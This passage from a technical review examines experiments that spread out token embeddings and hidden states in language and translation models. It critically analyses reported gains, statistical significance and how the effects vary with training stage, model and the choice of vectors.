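- ℓ2-repel replaces the angle with the squared Euclidean distance. Vectors could satisfy this penalty just by getting longer, so a second penalty limits their length.
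- Orthogonalisation penalises only pairs less than 90 degrees apart.

### Continued training

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained four released models on another 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with three random seeds per method. They compared the penalties with two simpler interventions: adding random noise to the token embeddings, and resetting the token embeddings at intervals. These are the average scores on ten language tasks:

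| Training | GPT-2 | GPT-2 medium | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 34.35 | 37.80 | 44.11 | 53.18 |
| Ordinary loss | 34.95 | 38.55 | 45.93 | 54.57 |
| Noisy embeddings | 35.15 | 38.16 | 46.17 | 53.78 |
| Embedding resets | 35.36 | 38.13 | 46.79 | 53.89 |
| Decorrelation | 35.41 | 38.81 | 46.62 | 55.01 |
| ℓ2-repel | 35.42 | 38.61 | 46.23 | 46.22 |
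| Orthogonalisation | 35.42 | 38.74 | 46.80 | 55.04 |
| Dispersion loss | 35.61 | 39.35 | 47.45 | 55.68 |

The dispersion loss has the highest average for every model, 0.66 to 1.52 points above ordinary training. For GPT-2, its lead over embedding resets and all three variants is not statistically significant. ℓ2-repel left Qwen3-1.7B seven points below its starting score. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to the balance between the method's two parts, because the vectors grow without limit if repulsion dominates and collapse if the length penalty dominates.

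The GPT-2 result also benefits from selection, because Liu and colleagues tried seven combinations of λ and τ on GPT-2, using the same ten tasks, and adopted the best one. The other six averaged 35.34, about the same as embedding resets. But selection on GPT-2 can't explain why the same settings also scored highest in the other three models.

In Qwen3-0.6B, most of the dispersion loss's gain over ordinary training came from two tasks. Scores rose by 5.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by 8.0 on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, which together account for 13.5 of the 15.2 points gained over all ten tasks. Noisy embeddings raised the same two scores by 5.1 and 5.5 points, and resets raised them by 4.3 and 7.3, so much of this improvement doesn't require a dispersion penalty.

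Liu and colleagues hypothesise that larger models perform better because they resist condensation. The dispersion loss greatly reduced condensation in GPT-2, but closed only 18 per cent of the performance gap to GPT-2 medium after the same ordinary training. So condensation, as they measure it, can explain only a small part of that gap, unless it does damage early in training that later dispersion can't repair.

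### Training from scratch

Training from scratch avoids that last problem. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on 156 billion tokens of web text, once with the ordinary loss and once with the dispersion loss added.

| Task | Ordinary loss | With dispersion loss | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANLI | 34.0 | 32.0 | −2.0 |
| LAMBADA | 24.0 | 27.5 | +3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 15.5 | 13.5 | −2.0 |
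| PIQA | 64.5 | 68.5 | +4.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 37.8 | 45.2 | +7.4 |
| WinoGrande | 58.0 | 54.5 | −3.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 41.5 | 40.0 | −1.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22.0 | 24.5 | +2.5 |
| MedMCQA | 26.5 | 29.5 | +3.0 |
| MMLU | 24.6 | 24.9 | +0.3 |
| Average | 34.84 | 36.01 | +1.17 |

Six tasks improved and four got worse. TruthfulQA accounts for 7.4 of the 11.7 points gained in total, and without it the average gain is 0.5 points. A higher TruthfulQA score doesn't always mean a better model. Among the released GPT-2 models, the score falls with size, from 40.3 for the smallest to 38.0 for GPT-2 XL, though it rises with size among the Qwen3 models. On ANLI, ARC-Challenge, MedMCQA and MMLU, both runs score within five points of random guessing.

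Liu and colleagues report no repeat runs for this comparison. Apart from TruthfulQA and MMLU, every score is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit 200 questions per task. With that many questions, the average gain would have a standard error of about 1.3 points if the two models' errors were independent. The actual error would be somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions, but the gain of 1.17 points could still easily be due to chance. In their summary for general readers, Liu and colleagues say only that the loss "modestly improves generalization".

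### Pushing hidden states apart early in training

Li and colleagues found that texts with more dispersed hidden states are easier to predict, so they tested whether forcing hidden states apart improves prediction. They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch, subtracting λ times the dispersion of each batch's hidden states from the loss. This "push-away" objective is the 2019 cosine penalty applied to hidden states instead of token embeddings. It shrinks the hidden states' components along their shared direction but doesn't specifically separate close neighbours.

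In a second setting, the training data mixed Wikipedia with Python code, and the objective covered only pairs with one vector from each. These are the test perplexities, without and then with the objective:

| Learning rate | Wikipedia only, step 500 | Wikipedia only, step 1,000 | Mixed data, Wikipedia, step 1,000 | Mixed data, code, step 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 226.1 / 217.5 | 111.3 / 108.2 | 171.7 / 158.8 | 23.8 / 22.3 |
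| 0.0007 | 195.0 / 193.8 | 96.7 / 93.6 | 175.7 / 150.2 | 22.8 / 20.8 |
| 0.0005 | 166.2 / 165.6 | 83.0 / 82.0 | 166.9 / 155.2 | 22.1 / 20.5 |

The objective lowered perplexity in every comparison, but the measurements come very early in training. Each step covers 32,768 tokens, so the model had seen only 33 million tokens by step 1,000, and perplexity on Wikipedia alone had halved since step 500. At the best learning rate, the objective lowered perplexity by 1.2 per cent at step 1,000. If perplexity keeps falling in inverse proportion to the number of steps, training without the objective would make up that difference in about 12 more steps. The objective may therefore speed up early learning without improving the finished model.

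Gains on the mixed data are larger, between 6 and 15 per cent at step 1,000. The average cosine between Wikipedia and code vectors equals the dot product of their mean directions, so the objective gives the two sources separate offsets. These offsets have a fixed effect on the logits, which could help the model quickly learn that Wikipedia and code use different tokens, one of the easiest things to learn about such a mixture. That benefit would come from telling the two sources apart rather than from dispersion in general.

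Li and colleagues also reversed the objective, rewarding similarity between hidden states, with λ = 0.1. After 1,000 steps, perplexity on Wikipedia was 19 to 28 points worse, rising from 83.0 to 101.7 at the best learning rate. They take this as support for a causal link, though they write that causality "cannot be definitively concluded".

Squeezing the vectors together hurt the model far more than pushing them apart helped it. This would make sense if a model needs its vectors to be spread out to some minimum degree and ordinary training already achieves that. GPT-2's final normalisation gives hidden states similar lengths, so when their directions are also similar, the logits can hardly differ between contexts unless the output embeddings grow very long.

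### Dispersion in translation models

Experiments on machine translation show that the effect of spreading vectors out during training depends on which vectors are spread. In *Representation Collapse in Machine Translation Through the Lens of Angular Dispersion* (2026), Tokarchuk, Nachesa and colleagues used Transformers with an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation.

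Their penalty avoids comparing all pairs of vectors. Points on a circle are most dispersed when they are evenly spaced, and the nearest evenly spaced arrangement is easy to find. The method projects the vectors onto random circles around the sphere and penalises their average distance from even spacing. A common offset and a needle both produce uneven spacing, so the penalty counteracts both.

Tokarchuk and colleagues trained on 34 million pairs of English and German sentences and applied the penalty to one set of vectors at a time. For the decoder's token embeddings, they sampled only from the rarer half of the vocabulary. The table gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, on test sets from 2018 and then 2019:

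| Model and dispersed vectors | English to German | German to English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large, none | 41.9 / 31.7 | 43.0 / 39.3 |
| Large, last hidden states | 41.6 / 31.7 | 42.5 / 39.0 |
| Large, token embeddings | 42.6 / 32.6 | 43.2 / 39.2 |
| Base, none | 40.9 / 30.9 | 41.7 / 37.8 |
| Base, last hidden states | 40.4 / 30.6 | 41.0 / 37.5 |
| Base, token embeddings | 41.2 / 31.2 | 41.5 / 37.8 |
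| Base, encoder output | 40.7 / 31.1 | 42.0 / 37.8 |

Dispersing the token embeddings improved translation into German by up to 0.9 points but made little difference to translation from German. Dispersing the decoder's last hidden states lowered seven of the eight scores and left one unchanged. In the large model, more dispersed token embeddings came with less dispersed last hidden states, so translation can improve even when hidden states are more similar.

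Most of the benefit seems to come from rare words. When translating into German, the ordinary large model never correctly produced tokens that occur fewer than 100 times, and dispersing the embeddings clearly improved its accuracy on them. This fits the evidence that rare tokens' embeddings drift together during training. The effect was similar but smaller for Romanian, where dispersing the embeddings raised scores on the 2016 test by 0.2 and 0.5 points.

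Dispersion still improved scores when the model was stored at lower precision. With 16-bit numbers, the large English-to-German model scored 31.7 without dispersion and 32.6 with it on the 2019 test, both the same as at full precision. When most weights had 8 bits, the scores fell to 27.5 and 28.0. The dispersed version lost slightly more, so dispersion didn't protect the model from rounding.

Dispersion can be essential in a model without a softmax. A continuous-output model predicts a vector directly, and its loss is one minus the cosine between this vector and the correct token's embedding. If the embeddings are trainable, the model can bring this loss to zero by making them all identical. Tokarchuk and colleagues observed this collapse, and the model's BLEU score was 0. Adding the dispersion penalty raised the score to 33.2, but fixed random embeddings did slightly better, at 33.9. The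 best score, 36.6, came from fixed embeddings taken from an ordinary translation model trained with the penalty. In an ordinary language model, the softmax makes complete collapse a poor solution.

### Spreading vectors within classes

In fine-tuning for classification, a penalty that spreads all vectors evenly can break up the classes. Kudrjashov and colleagues therefore apply their penalty to each class separately. It uses simplicial geometry, which describes a set of points by how they become connected as the allowed distance between them grows. The distances at which separate groups first join are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network connecting all the points.

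The penalty falls as the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ rises, where pᵢ is an edge's share of the total length. The entropy is greatest when all edges are equally long. A filtering step first discards edges that look like noise. Kudrjashov and colleagues fine-tuned a model five times in each of four settings. The tasks were MRPC, which tests paraphrase recognition, and CoLA, which tests grammar. They measured anisotropy as the first principal component's share of the variance after centring.

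| Model and task | Anisotropy, without / with penalty | Score, without / with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, MRPC | 0.733 / 0.483 | 0.892 / 0.889 |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 0.832 / 0.611 | 0.908 / 0.911 |
| BERT, CoLA | 0.660 / 0.468 | 0.575 / 0.588 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 0.700 / 0.512 | 0.608 / 0.609 |

Anisotropy fell by about a third or less, and scores barely changed, except that BERT improved on CoLA. That improvement probably didn't come from the lower anisotropy, because without the filtering step the penalty lowered anisotropy almost as far, to 0.478, but the score was 0.572, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

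### Making vectors less isotropic

Rudman and Eickhoff found that fine-tuning worked better when they made hidden states less isotropic. Their method, I-STAR, adds λ(1 − IsoScore*) to the loss, where IsoScore* is their version of IsoScore for small batches. A positive λ raises covariance isotropy, and a negative λ lowers it. They compute the score on the hidden states of all layers together.

They fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase, logical inference and question answering, with five random seeds. For each of the 27 combinations of model and task, they tried three positive and three negative values of λ, and the best value was always negative. Models with more isotropic hidden states generally scored lower, most clearly on SQuAD, RTE and STS-B.

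Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the best I-STAR settings improved 21 of the 27 results, worsened five and left one unchanged. The average gain was 0.50 points for ALBERT, 0.31 for BERT and 0.25 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT had both the largest gain, 1.23 points on RTE, and the largest loss, 1.15 points on QNLI.

These gains are small enough that tuning could explain them. I-STAR had 24 settings for each model and task, counting the four values of the parameter that stabilises the covariance estimate. A five-seed average has a standard error of about 0.16 points. If Rudman and Eickhoff selected settings on the scores they report, and all 24 settings were equally good, the best would beat their average by about 0.3 points by chance.

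But chance can't explain why the best λ was always negative. If the sign made no difference, the probability of 27 negative values in a row would be about 1 in 130 million. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that raising isotropy with this penalty hurts fine-tuning, but weak evidence that lowering it helps. There may also be little isotropy left to remove. In models fine-tuned on SST-2 with a cosine penalty, which hardly affects isotropy, the last layer's IsoScore was between 0.004 and 0.007.

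The cosine penalty, with λ = 1, also hurt performance. It lowered 20 of the 27 results, and the average over all 27 fell by 0.69 points. ALBERT lost about five points on both RTE and CoLA. Rudman and Eickhoff show that the penalty mainly moves the mean of the hidden states, particularly in one coordinate.

### Both penalties in continued pretraining

*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* tested the same two penalties on language modelling. In the final layers of nine models, languages with less training data had higher average cosines and lower IsoScores. The study then trained each model further on ten African languages, one at a time, with each penalty applied to the last hidden states.

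The penalties moved the two measures almost independently. Compared with the original models, training with the cosine penalty lowered the average cosine by between 0.18 and 0.69, while IsoScore stayed the same or fell by up to 0.011. Training with I-STAR raised IsoScore by up to 0.029, but the average cosine changed little more than it did in ordinary training. These are the average test scores:

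| Model | Ordinary loss | Cosine penalty | I-STAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 20.5 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21.6 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.3 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.7 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 25.9 | 26.3 | 25.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.0 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.2 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 36.3 | 36.4 | 36.2 |

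Neither penalty made much difference. The study concludes that the cosine penalty marginally helps the larger models, but only Gemma 3 4B gained more than 0.1 points. Negative values of λ for I-STAR had worked best in fine-tuning but did not help in the pilot runs.

### Why the results differ

Rudman and Eickhoff argue that earlier studies favoured isotropy because they measured it with average cosine. The African-language experiment confirms that a penalty can change one measure without the other. But the choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict, because both penalties hurt performance in fine-tuning and neither had much effect in continued pretraining. The choice of vectors matters more in the translation experiments, where the same penalty improved translation into German when applied to token embeddings and worsened it when applied to the last hidden states.

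The stage of training fits the results better. Penalties on similarity or unevenness clearly hurt performance only in fine-tuning, except that ℓ2-repel damaged Qwen3-1.7B and translation showed small losses. Most fine-tuning tasks have only a few labels, and tight clusters for a few classes necessarily concentrate the variance in a few directions. The simplicial penalty supports this explanation, because it kept the classes separate and greatly reduced anisotropy with almost no loss in performance. Rudman and Eickhoff limit their claim to fine-tuning, in which a model has to change its hidden states within a small number of steps. No experiment here applies one penalty to the same model in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the results can't separate the effect of the type of task from that of the stage of training.

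Model size does little to explain why spreading vectors out helps some models and hurts others. BERT and the smallest GPT-2 are about the same size, but the cosine penalty hurt BERT on most tasks, while the dispersion loss slightly helped GPT-2. Among the four models that Liu and colleagues trained further, the smallest GPT-2 was the most condensed but gained the least from dispersion. It should have gained the most if condensation holds small models back.

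General regularisation could account for part of the gains. In GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B, resetting the token embeddings achieved 62 and 57 per cent of the dispersion loss's improvement over ordinary training. But in GPT-2 medium and Qwen3-1.7B, resetting the embeddings and adding noise both did worse than ordinary training, while the dispersion loss still helped. General regularisation therefore can't explain all of the dispersion loss's benefit, unless the resets and noise were too strong for those two models.

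In GPT-2, raising the penalty weight λ from 0.01 to 1 barely changed the average score, which went from 35.36 to 35.29. A gain caused by dispersion should normally depend on how much dispersion the penalty produces, but Liu and colleagues don't report the cosines for each setting. If even the weakest penalty removed most of the condensation, the flat scores would be compatible with a causal effect. The ablation by depth also suggests a causal effect, because the penalty helped more in the later half of GPT-2's layers, where condensation is strongest, than in the earlier half.
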